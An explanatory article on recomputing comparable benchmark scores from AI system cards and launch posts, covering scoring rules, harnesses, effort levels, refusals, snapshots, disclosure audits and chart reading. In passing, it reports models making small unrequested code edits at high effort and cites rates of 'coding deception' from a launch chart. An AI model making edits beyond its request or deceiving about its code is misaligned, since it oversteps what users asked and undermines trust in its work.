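# Recomputing comparable benchmark scores from frontier AI system cards

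## What a published benchmark score is made of

AI developers test a new model on benchmarks before releasing it, then publish the results, mostly as percentages. A benchmark is a set of tasks and a procedure for grading attempts at them. The scores appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capability and safety tests, and often also in a launch post, the web page that announces the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages.

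Readers compare these percentages to judge which model is stronger, but two developers can publish different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. On AutomationBench, a test of business chores such as sending an email and updating a sales lead, OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 18.1%, while Anthropic's card lists it at 19.6%. On OSWorld 2.0, where a model operates a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks, Anthropic's card lists Claude Opus 5 at 75.4%, while OpenAI's post lists it at 70.2%. Recomputation is the attempt to derive scores that measure the same thing from such figures and the footnotes and charts around them.

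### From one task to a percentage

In SWE-bench, a test of programming ability, for example, each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The model receives the report and the project's code, and edits the code. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model never saw. The first set failed before the original programmers fixed the problem, and the second passed both before and after the fix. The attempt earns a 1 if every test in both sets passes, and a 0 otherwise.

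A published score is an average of such grades. Let $N$ be the number of tasks (the denominator), $r$ the number of runs of each task, and $g_{ij}$ the grade of run $j$ on task $i$. Then

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} g_{ij}\right)$$

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line engineering problems. With $N = 66$ and $r = 15$, that score summarizes 990 grades.

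The grade can also be a fraction. OSWorld 2.0 divides each of its 108 tasks into weighted checkpoints, and Anthropic reports two scores from the same runs, the average credit (77.9% for Fable 5.1) and the share of tasks with every checkpoint met (41.7%). *FrontierCS* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems with no single right answer, gives zero to a solution worse than a trivial baseline, full marks to one that beats a human expert's, and partial credit to anything in between.

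### Four scoring rules on one table

When a model attempts each task several times, the developer needs a rule for turning the several grades into one. Suppose a model tries five arithmetic problems four times each, and a selector, a procedure without access to the correct answers, picks one attempt per problem to submit.

| Task | Correct answer | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Solved | Selector's pick |
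|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 4 of 4 | Attempt 2 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 3 of 4 | Attempt 1 |
| C | 30 | 28 | 30 | 28 | 25 | 1 of 4 | Attempt 2 |
| D | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 1 of 4 | Attempt 4 |
| E | 41 | 40 | 44 | 40 | 39 | 0 of 4 | Attempt 3 |

**Pass@1** is the average chance that a single attempt solves a task. The model got 9 of its 20 attempts right, so pass@1 is 45%. This is the formula above with $N = 5$ and $r = 4$. The individual columns score 40%, 60%, 60% and 20%, and a developer who ran the benchmark once could have published any of these.

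**Pass@k** is the share of tasks solved by at least one of $k$ attempts. Four of the five tasks were solved at least once in four attempts, so pass@4 is 80%. The fair way to compute pass@2 is to average over all six pairs of attempts. Every pair solves A and B, three of the six pairs solve C, three solve D, and none solves E, so pass@2 is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 5, or 60%.

**Best-of-n** is the score when a selector picks one answer from each group of $n$. The selector might be a second model that rates the answers, or a set of tests that the first model wrote. Here it picked correct answers for A, B and C but not for D, even though one was available, so best-of-4 is 60%. A perfect selector would have reached 80%, the same as pass@4.

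**Majority voting** submits the most common answer. It succeeds on A and B, but fails on C and D, where the wrong answers 28 and 8 are more common than the right ones. The resulting score is 40%, below that of a single average attempt. Voting helps when a model's wrong answers vary, but hurts when the model repeats the same one. It also needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, so it suits mathematics better than software.

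Names for these rules vary. *FrontierCS* uses "Score@5" for the best of five trials on each problem and "Avg@5" for their mean. If the trials were graded pass or fail, these would be pass@5 and pass@1.

### The choices that fix the number

Some of a developer's choices determine which grades enter the average and how they are combined. Others change the grades themselves, by changing what happens during the runs or how the grader marks them. Arithmetic can sometimes undo a choice about averaging, but it can't supply grades that were never produced.

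A benchmark score is an average, so it depends on the **tasks included**. Leaving tasks out raises the score if the model would have done worse on them than on the rest, and lowers it if it would have done better. On ProgramBench, where a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form, Anthropic counted only 166 of the 200 tasks, because on the other 34 even the original program failed too many of the hidden tests. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure trouble.

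Averaging over more **attempts** doesn't change the expected pass@1, but it makes the published score vary less from one evaluation to the next. Anthropic averages five runs by default, while *AutomationBench* (2026) reports scores from a single run. The **selection rule** matters far more, because counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds can only raise the score. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does.

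The **treatment of refusals** now has a large effect on scores because safety filters block some models from answering questions in biology and cybersecurity. Counting a refusal as a failure lowers the score, while passing the question to a fallback model produces a score that combines the abilities of two models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives an extreme case from the testing company Vals AI. Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when an older Claude model answered the questions Fable refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

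A new **benchmark version** can remove broken tasks or rewrite their tests, which changes a model's score even when the model stays the same. In 2024, OpenAI had human reviewers filter SWE-bench down to the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original and 33.2% on the new set.

The **harness** is the software around a model during a test, which sets its tools, memory, prompts and limits. The same model can solve more tasks with a better harness. Epoch AI found that switching harnesses changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A harness can even do the work itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes one that retried failed requests, removed duplicate records and submitted the final result. With it, a rule-based program with no language model scored 96.8, while the leading models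 scored 97.5. Scores also depend on the computing resources available during the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the tightest and most generous resource limits, with the model and harness held fixed.

The **effort level** controls how much a model reasons before and while it answers. More effort usually raises the score, but on FrontierCode, a test of whether a code change is fit to merge, Fable 5.1 peaks at medium effort because at higher settings it makes small unrequested edits that the benchmark counts as failures. Two similar phrases can therefore refer to different scores. Anthropic's default is "max effort", the top setting, while OpenAI reports the "maximum at any effort", the best result selected from all settings.

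Two models with nearly the same name can differ in strength if they are different **model snapshots**, meaning the particular saved state and configuration tested. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, and Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 55.8% for Fable. OpenAI's comparison table lists an ExploitGym score under Fable 5.1 that is for Mythos, according to a footnote.

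Finally, a more lenient **grader** raises every score. This matters most when the grader is a language model. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), replacing the grading model with one from another family raised scores by about 11.5 points and left the ranking of the systems unchanged.

Publications often omit several of these settings. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) rates how fully benchmark papers describe their own test runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The eight papers on agents (models that act through tools over many steps) averaged 0.38. This figure is a rough indication of habits in the field, because a single auditor did the rating and the sample included no system cards.

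### Why analysts recompute instead of rerunning

Rerunning both models under the same conditions would be a cleaner remedy, but outsiders often can't do this because they lack access to some models. Anthropic offers Mythos only to organizations that apply for access (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI ran its exploit tests on a version of GPT-6 Astra without the released product's safeguards. Graders can also become unavailable. Anthropic could not use Gemini 3 Pro, the original judge for the research-report benchmark DRACO, because it is no longer offered.

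Private tasks are another obstacle, and the model's terms of use can matter as much as the benchmark's secrecy. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the private questions for 30 days.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts that model's cost at $26.54 per task on the testing firm's own index. Costs differ between benchmarks, but at that price the 990 runs behind a single Terminal-Bench figure would cost about $26,000.

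A rerun also uses its own settings. Epoch AI measured an average of about 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond over 16 runs, while Anthropic had published 65%. Epoch AI attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not determine which ones.

### Three possible outcomes

A recomputation is an **exact recovery** when the published numbers leave only one possible value. For example, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports results on 262 SRE Bench tasks, 195 of which involved help from fallback models. The score was 22.90% with that help and 10.69% with every assisted task counted as a failure. Only 60 solved tasks give the higher score, and only 28 give the lower, so Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 41.8%. Comparing this rate with other scores needs care because those 67 are the tasks that the safety filters let through, and they may be easier or harder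 than the rest.

More often the result is an **identification interval**, the range of values a score could take given the published facts, before any allowance for sampling noise. For example, OpenAI's post gives GPT-6 Astra a partial-credit score of 72.6% on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0. A task passes only with full credit, so the strict pass rate cannot exceed 72.6%. It could be as low as zero, because the model could have missed a checkpoint on every task. This interval is correct but too wide to be of much use. Other intervals are tighter. The 34 missing ProgramBench tasks leave a range of at most 17 points for the score on the full set of 200, and the toy model's pass@4 alone leaves its pass@1 anywhere from 20% to 80%.

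The third possibility is a figure that **cannot be recovered**. On DRACO, Anthropic replaced the missing judge, Gemini 3 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.6 and warned against direct comparison with the original paper, whose appendix shows that the choice of judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points. The score Gemini 3 Pro would have given cannot be calculated from Anthropic's average, and is only guaranteed to lie between 0 and 100%. An analyst can still estimate the shift from models that both judges have graded. This assumes that the change of judge affects the new model about as much as it affected the old ones, which the published scores cannot confirm.

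## Recording the settings behind each score

The settings a developer published determine whether an analyst can recover a score exactly, only bound it, or do neither. The analyst first collects these settings in a recording sheet, a table with one row per published score and one column for each choice that affected the score. Each score needs its own row because two scores on the same line of a developer's table can come from different setups.

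The example below shows two full rows of the sheet, transposed so each row appears as a column. Both scores are for FrontierCode 1.1 Main, which tests whether a code change is fit to merge. The first comes from OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and the second from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.

| Column | GPT-6 Astra, 53.3% | Claude Opus 5, 53.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks included | Not stated | 150 in the benchmark; number in the main set not stated |
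| Attempts | Not stated | 5 |
| Selection rule | Not stated | None (mean of the 5) |
| Refusals | Not stated | Not stated |
| Benchmark version | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Harness | Added developer message; rest not stated | Official evaluation, prompt unchanged |
| Effort level | Best of all settings; which one not stated | Best of five settings (medium) |
| Model snapshot | Research environment or API | Final snapshot (the card's default) |
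| Grader | Not stated | Hidden tests and a rubric, partly marked by an unnamed model |
| Run by | Not stated | Cognition, the company that made the benchmark |
| Source | Launch post, September 2026: score table, footnotes | System card, July 2026: FrontierCode section |

The source needs a date because developers revise their documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, had new change-log entries by September 9.

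The two scores differ by only 0.1 points, and the difference in the harness row is a reason not to read anything into that gap. OpenAI gave Astra a developer message, which is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's request. It included instructions to avoid unrelated cleanup and needless new test files. Opus 5, like Fable 5.1, loses points at high effort by making unrequested edits. Anthropic had found that a brief instruction to stay in scope recovered most of the loss, but it published the scores without that instruction, so Opus 5 lacked a kind of help that Astra had. OpenAI says that its message resembles one in Codex, its coding product, and that it did not optimize the wording for the test. The setup is therefore realistic for Codex users, but the two scores still aren't comparable, and OpenAI gives no Astra score without the message.

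### Where to look

An analyst fills in the sheet by working from general statements to specific ones, checking the score table and its caption, the footnotes, the benchmark's own section, the appendix, and finally any methodology page or other document that these cite. A specific statement overrides a general one. The analyst enters "Not stated" only after finding nothing in any of these places, so a blank cell always means unfinished work. Marking the entries that rest on a general default also helps, since a developer can easily forget to list an exception.

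In the caption of the Opus 5 card's summary table, Anthropic gives the default settings as max effort, averaged over five trials, but there are many exceptions. Later in the card, the Toolathlon score is averaged over three trials and the ArXivMath score over four, while the Global MMLU score comes from a single trial. Anthropic also changed SWE-bench Multimodal, which adds screenshots to programming problems. According to the appendix, it removed one task and dropped unreliable tests from the pass criteria of four others.

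A document sometimes gives two scores for the same model on the same benchmark. For FrontierBench v0.1, a set of 74 command-line tasks, the summary table uses results from an outside evaluator, Harbor, which gave Opus 5 43.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 34.4%, with Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness. The section on the benchmark gives results from Anthropic's runs, which used a simpler harness, mini-SWE-agent, for both models. Opus 5 scored 44.4% and Sol 37.5% in those runs. Opus 5 leads by 8.9 points in the first pair and 6.9 in the second. Each score gets its own row, and the analyst should compare scores within a pair.

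General statements can also conflict. Anthropic says early in the card that its evaluations include safeguards unless otherwise specified. But in the section on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, it says that production safety interventions are disabled "as elsewhere in this card". The two statements are consistent if the first refers to refusals the model learned in training and the second to separate filters that screen its traffic. But on OfficeQA, a test of reading old Treasury documents, Anthropic ran Opus 5 with those filters on and the older models listed beside it with them off. The refusals column should therefore record the statement made for the specific benchmark where there is one, and otherwise note that the default is ambiguous.

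### The settings in the GPT-6 Astra post

OpenAI's "maximum at any effort" rule applies to every row of its tables. The rule provides only part of the information needed for the effort column, because OpenAI doesn't say which effort level produced the highest score on each benchmark or how many levels it tried. Taking the best of several noisy results also raises a score slightly.

The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports a score of 59.5% on MCP-Atlas, a test of using software tools, and notes in a footnote that the model reached 62.7% at high effort, one setting below the top. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, scored 62.3%. Under Anthropic's rule of reporting max effort, Opus 4.6 was 2.8 points behind Opus 4.5. It would have been at least 0.4 points ahead under OpenAI's rule, provided that Opus 4.5 did not score higher at another setting.

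OpenAI used its own harness to run Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that a model must work out without instructions. According to the footnote, the harness changes two settings to match real-world use and does not specifically target the benchmark, but OpenAI doesn't name the settings in the post. The entry for Astra's 99.9% should therefore read "provider harness, two unnamed changes". The 30.2% for Opus 5 on the same line has no such note.

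OpenAI reran the Claude models on HealthBench Professional, a set of clinical conversations graded against written criteria. It used GPT-5.4 as the grader, whereas Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 5 scored 56.4% in OpenAI's run and 59.8% in Anthropic's, both after a penalty for long answers. Anthropic's table compares its 59.8% with the 60.5% that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Opus 5 seems to trail by 0.7 points, but in OpenAI's table it trails by 4.1. OpenAI's comparison is probably more consistent, because OpenAI describes grading with GPT-5.4 as part of the intended procedure and so presumably graded its own models the same way. However, GPT-5.4 is related to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI chose the settings for a competitor's models.

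The same footnote affects the refusals column. When Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI let Opus 5 answer it, so the 58.1% listed for Fable 5.1 partly reflects Opus 5's answers. The footnote doesn't cover what happened when the older Fable 5 refused.

For BenchCAD, OpenAI took Claude scores from runs on an altered test. In this benchmark, a model writes code to reproduce a mechanical part from pictures, and the score measures how much the resulting shape overlaps the original. OpenAI's footnote mentions three modifications and cites the Fable 5.1 card. The 82.1% OpenAI lists for Opus 5 matches the 0.821 in Anthropic's card for that model, which describes two changes. Anthropic corrected a typo in the prompt that had mixed up the camera positions, and it made the grader accept an equivalent output format. Anthropic also tested on a random 1,000 of the 17,900 files, while OpenAI used all of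 them for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These differences are smaller than they look. The benchmark's code now contains both corrections, so OpenAI may have run Astra with them too. Anthropic has found that scores on its 1,000-file sample stay within 0.01, or 1 point, of those on the full set. Astra's lead of almost 14 points over Opus 5 is well outside that margin, but GPT-5.6 Sol's lead of 1.2 points over Opus 5 barely exceeds it.

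Time and turn limits belong in the harness column, and they can affect a score more than a changed prompt does. OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench from 20 browser flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, a sevenfold difference. According to a footnote, the 5.5% is an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is 3.4 times that figure. On ExploitGym, a related test, OpenAI lifted the six-hour time limit for both of its own models and reports that this made little difference because they work fast.

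### Scores from the highest-scoring snapshot

The snapshot column is easy to fill for most capability tests, because Anthropic runs them on the final, released model by default. But during the training of Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots for dangerous capabilities, including "helpful-only" versions without safeguards. It states that many of its dangerous-capability evaluations "measure whichever snapshot scored highest". In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic applies this rule to the automated chemical and biological tests to estimate the upper limit of the model's ability.

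This suits the purpose of those tests, because a company deciding how much protection a model needs risks more by underestimating the danger than by overestimating it. But the resulting scores are poorly suited to comparing models. The best snapshot on one test may not be the best on the next, so a list of such scores may not describe any single model, and some may belong to a version that the public cannot use.

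For example, Anthropic lists Opus 5 at 0.59 and the more capable Mythos 5 at 0.56 on a test of virology questions with images, but it doesn't say how many snapshots of each model it tried. If it tried more of Opus 5, that could account for some of the gap. The entry in the sheet should be "highest of several, number not stated", and the analyst should keep that label when copying the figure into a table of released models.

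Elsewhere in the Opus 5 card, the tests of AI research ability used an earlier snapshot that Anthropic judged representative. The tests of several agents working together used a pre-release configuration without safety filters, and Anthropic warns that these scores are useful only for comparing the setups with one another.

### Signs of an unstated setting

Footnotes don't list every setting. An analyst can often tell from an inconsistency that a setting is missing, even when the documents don't show what it was.

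A note on one model's settings leaves the other models' settings unclear. Those settings can change a comparison substantially, as in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card. Its summary table lists Opus 4.6 at 65.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GPT-5.2 at 64.7%, with no note on either. According to the caption of a chart two pages later, the second score belongs to GPT-5.2-Codex, running in OpenAI's Codex harness. The same model scored 57.5% in Terminus-2, the harness that Anthropic used for Claude. Opus 4.6 leads by 0.7 points in the summary table and by 7.9 points when both models use Terminus-2.

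Both figures are valid. The first compares each model in a harness that suits it, and the second compares them in a common harness, which may suit one of them better. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a study of harnesses on a test for general-purpose assistants, explains that a published score combines the model's ability with the effect of its harness. If the harness column is empty, the analyst can't tell whether a lead comes from the model or the harness.

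A changed attempt count is a weaker sign. Anthropic averaged most Opus 4.6 scores over five trials but used 25 for SWE-bench, then went back to five in the Opus 5 card. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, it ran 15 trials for Opus 4.6, 10 for GPT-5.2-Codex and five for Gemini 3 Pro. Extra runs don't bias an average if the developer chose the number in advance, but they do if the developer kept adding runs until the result looked good. There is no evidence of that here, and Opus 4.6 averaged 80.8% over its 25 trials on SWE-bench Verified, just below its predecessor's 80.9%. A changed count is still a reason to check whether the prompt or harness changed too.

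When a system card gives two different scores for the same benchmark, the difference can point to a missing setting. The Opus 4.6 card lists 68.8% for ARC-AGI-2 in its summary table and 69.17% in the text. Rounding can't explain this, since 69.17 rounds to 69.2. The text specifies high effort, while the table's default is max effort, so the two scores probably come from different effort levels.

The most useful check is to compare the score a launch post reports for a rival model with the score in that model's own system card. The table below does this for two Claude models, using the Opus 5 card from July and the Astra post from September.

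| Benchmark | Opus 5: Anthropic | Opus 5: OpenAI | Fable 5: Anthropic | Fable 5: OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 90.8% | 90.8% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.4% | 53.4% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| AutomationBench | 26.0% | 26.9% | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7% | 63.6% | 63.9% | 63.8% |
| HealthBench Professional | 59.8% | 56.4% | 66.0% (Mythos 5) | 60.9% |
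| DeepSWE v1.1 | 68.8% | 73.7% | 69.7% | 69.9% |

Identical figures suggest that both companies used the same source. Four of the six Opus 5 scores differ between Anthropic's table and OpenAI's, and OpenAI's footnotes explain only the difference on HealthBench Professional. The largest unexplained gap is on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, where Opus 5 scores 68.8% in Anthropic's table and 73.7% in OpenAI's. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 72.7% in both, so it ranks above Opus 5 in Anthropic's table and below it in OpenAI's.

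Effort is one possible cause, since Opus 5 might score higher on DeepSWE below Anthropic's default of max effort. Anthropic's card includes a chart of DeepSWE scores by effort level that could confirm or rule this out. Alternatively, OpenAI may have taken its number from a later document or a public leaderboard. Until one of these explanations is confirmed, the harness and effort entries for the 73.7% remain "not stated".

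The rounding of a score can also help to trace its source. OpenAI lists Opus 5 at "70%" on ExploitBench, in a row where its own models' scores have a decimal place. Anthropic's card gives the same whole-number figure for the percentage of capability flags (steps toward a working attack) captured over three randomly chosen trials. In those runs, the harness prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early. The average single trial captured 10.14 of 16 flags, or 63%. The 70% figure may be higher because it credits a flag if any of the three trials captured it, or because some flaws offer fewer than 16 flags. OpenAI doesn't say whether Astra's 100% was calculated the same way.

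A missing task count is the hardest sign to interpret, because readers tend to assume that a score covers the full benchmark. The Astra post gives a count for only one test, the set of 20 browser flaws. Anthropic is usually more explicit. It ran 1,235 of the 1,251 tasks in Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark and states that it excluded the other 16 before testing because of data defects. But for BioMysteryBench, a set of biology data puzzles, it reports that it removed three problems from one part and six from another, but not how many remain.

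### How often the settings are missing

Moghadasi and Ghaderi call one version of this problem "silent subsetting", in which researchers report a result on a benchmark after running only part of it, without saying so or without saying how they chose the part. They think the usual motive is cost, since the full SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks and a run in an elaborate harness can cost thousands of dollars per model. They call it a recurring pattern but don't count the papers that do it.

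One audit of benchmark papers began with two reports that differed by about ten points on SWE-bench Verified for what was nominally the same model. After an afternoon of reading, the auditors still couldn't tell which figure to cite. They then chose five fields to check: the benchmark's identity, the harness, the inference settings (how the model was queried), the cost, and a breakdown of failures. One auditor read twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, along with their code repositories, and scored each field 0, 0.5 or 1. The four older question-and-answer or coding benchmarks averaged 0.66, compared with 0.38 for the eight agent benchmarks. None of the eight reported the cost of running the models or identified its software environment by a digest, a fingerprint that changes whenever the contents do.

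The individual scores are less reliable than the overall pattern. AgentBench received full marks for inference settings because its paper stated the sampling method and the number of attempts. The SWE-bench paper also stated both but received half marks, partly for omitting the inference engine, which AgentBench had omitted too. Giving SWE-bench full marks would raise the average for agent benchmarks only from 0.38 to 0.39. The agent papers averaged 0.44 on the harness field, which doesn't apply to the older benchmarks. That field therefore raises the agent average, contrary to what the authors suggest, and leaving it out would slightly widen the gap with the older benchmarks.

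The environment digest and run date are worth adding to a recording sheet when a source provides them. The digest shows whether two runs used the same software. The date matters because a company can point an existing model name at a new version without announcing it.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined public databases of benchmark results into one collection covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They then checked each combination of model, benchmark and metric for a minimum set of settings. For ordinary benchmarks, these were temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, and the maximum output length. Agent benchmarks also needed details such as the harness and the limits on the run. Of 50,461 combinations, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one required setting, and every agent result lacked its run limits.

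They also compared developers with outside testers on 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported. The outside testers' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' included none. This probably overstates how secretive developers are. The collection draws on leaderboards, testing software and volunteer contributions, so a setting in a system card's footnote counts only if someone has transcribed it. Some disclosures also don't fit the fields. For example, Anthropic writes that it used "default sampling settings", which gives some information about temperature but no number.

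The minimum set also requires little. Two results could both list temperature and output length and still differ in effort level, grader or task subset, which account for most of the discrepancies between the OpenAI and Anthropic documents. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of scores in which more than one organization had reported a result for the same model and metric. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for sampling noise, so some of those differences may be due to chance. Such checks are rarely possible, because only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

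## Reading scores off charts

Some missing entries in the recording sheet can only be filled in from a chart. For example, an analyst can check whether effort level explains the 4.9-point difference between Claude Opus 5's two DeepSWE scores by measuring the plotted scores on Anthropic's chart. The measurement doesn't have to be very precise, because that difference spans about 20 pixels on an axis that runs from 0 to 100 over 400 pixels.

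### Labels and the bars under them

Before measuring a bar, the analyst should look for a printed value on it, in the caption and in the surrounding text. On a web page, the value may also be in the alternative text (a description for people who use screen readers) or in the code behind the chart. Charts made with web tools such as D3 and Vega-Lite contain their own data, as Masson, Malacria and colleagues note in *ChartDetective*.

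Value labels make chart readings much more accurate. He, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, drew 50 charts with and without value labels and had Gemini 2.5 Flash read both versions. Its average error was 1.3–1.8% with labels and 7.2–7.4% without, depending on the prompt.

A label can still be wrong, so the analyst should compare it with the bar. OpenAI's launch video for GPT-5 in August 2025 included a SWE-bench chart with scores of 74.9% for GPT-5, 69.1% for o3 and 30.8% for GPT-4o. The bars for o3 and GPT-4o were the same height, as PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* points out. Another bar, labeled 52.8%, was taller than o3's, according to FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025). By the labels, GPT-5 led o3 by 5.8 points, but the bars made the lead look much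 larger.

A later chart in the video showed rates of "coding deception", where lower is better. GPT-5's bar was labeled 50.0% and o3's 47.4%, but GPT-5's bar was shorter, so the labels conflict with the bar heights on which model did better. The analyst can't tell from the chart alone which is right, and should record the discrepancy and look for the rates in another document.

An axis that starts above zero can't explain either chart, because it changes the ratios between bars but not their order. A stricter check uses three bars. If their heights are $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ and their labels are $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, then on any linear axis

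$$\frac{h_2-h_3}{h_1-h_2} = \frac{v_2-v_3}{v_1-v_2}$$

The starting point of the axis cancels out, so this works even when the axis has no numbers. For scores of 74.9, 69.1 and 30.8, the height difference between the second and third bars should be 6.6 times the difference between the first and second. In OpenAI's chart, the ratio was zero because the second and third bars were the same height.

Even a careful reading can only recover what was drawn, which may not match the underlying data. *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared figures in biology preprints with their authors' released data and found eight that apparently disagreed. In one, a bar ended at about 7.7 when the value in the data was 8.28.

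### Extracting vector coordinates

The analyst should check how a PDF stores an unlabeled chart. A raster image stores only pixels, while a vector chart stores drawing instructions, including the position of each bar and marker. Zooming in usually shows which one it is, because vector edges stay sharp and raster edges break into blocks.

For a vector chart, the analyst can convert the page to SVG, a text format for vector graphics, and read the coordinates from the file. *Vector graphics extraction and analysis of electrical resistance data in Nature* (2022) describes how to do this for a physics figure. The analyst selects a data series by its color, then removes any matching shapes that belong to the legend or to other figures on the page. This method also recovers points completely hidden behind others.

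This method has already helped correct a well-known AI result. The 2022 Chinchilla paper, on how large a language model should be for a given computing budget, showed many of its training runs only as colored points on a chart. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) recovered the points from the SVG coordinates and colors and challenged one of the paper's confidence intervals as implausibly narrow. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, extracted 115 points automatically and got an interval more than 40 times as wide as the published one.

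Sun and Xiao also derive a limit on the error. A chart places a value $v$ at the coordinate $av+b$, where $a$ is the scale and $b$ the offset. If the file stores coordinates in steps of $\Delta$, and the analyst's estimates of $a$ and $b$ have a relative error of at most $\varepsilon$, then the recovered value $\hat v$ satisfies, to a close approximation,

$$|\hat v - v| \le \frac{\Delta}{2|a|} + \varepsilon\left(|v| + \left|\frac{b}{a}\right|\right)$$

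The first term is rounding in the file, which is usually negligible. The second is the error in locating the axis, which Sun and Xiao put at 0.01% to 0.1% of the axis range, or 0.01 to 0.1 points on an axis from 0 to 100.

### Measuring pixels

For a raster chart, the analyst should find the largest available version of the image, since enlarging a small one adds no detail. Tools such as WebPlotDigitizer turn mouse clicks into values, but the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. It needs two axis ticks with printed values $v_1$ and $v_2$, at pixel positions $p_1$ and $p_2$. If the top of the bar or the center of the marker is at position $p$, its value on a linear axis is

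$$v = v_1 + \frac{p-p_1}{p_2-p_1}\,(v_2-v_1)$$

Suppose the tick for 0 is at row 520 of the image, the tick for 100 is at row 120, and the top of a bar is at row 237. The bar is 283 pixels tall and the ticks are 400 pixels apart, so the bar's value is 283/400, or 70.75%.

One pixel on this axis is 0.25 points. If the measured positions of the bar and both ticks could each be off by one pixel, the worst-case error is 0.5 points. With ticks at 0 and 20 instead, it would be about 1.8 points, because the score is then extrapolated from a short stretch of axis to a point far beyond it. The two ticks should therefore be as far apart as possible.

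The analyst should read every chart twice, recalibrating each time. This catches mistakes such as clicking the wrong tick. If the two readings differ by more than the expected error, averaging them would hide the problem.

### Shortened and logarithmic axes

An axis that starts above zero allows a finer reading. If 400 pixels cover only the range from 60 to 80, one pixel is 0.05 points. A 70% bar reaches halfway up this axis, so an analyst who assumed that the axis started at zero would read it as 40%. The two ticks used to set the scale need printed values, and if the axis has a break, both must be on the same side of it as the point being measured.

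Token counts and costs often appear on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios. The formula becomes

$$v = v_1\left(\frac{v_2}{v_1}\right)^{(p-p_1)/(p_2-p_1)}$$

Suppose a logarithmic axis has ticks for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens at pixels 100, 250 and 400. A point at pixel 325 represents about 31,600 tokens, but a linear formula fitted to the outer two ticks would give 75,250. You can tell which formula applies by checking a third tick. In this example, the linear formula gives 50,500 at the middle tick, which is labeled 10,000.

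A one-pixel error on this axis changes the value by about 1.5%, wherever the point is. Reading the chart by eye produces much larger errors. Zhang and colleagues describe an AI model that read a point on a logarithmic axis as 300 when the true value was 252.59, an error of 19%.

### Curves against tokens or cost

If a curve has markers, the analyst should take readings only at them, because the line between them is interpolation. Where the curve is nearly flat, the score is easy to read, but the number of tokens needed to reach it is hard to estimate. If a score rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, misreading the score by half a point changes the estimated token count by about 12%.

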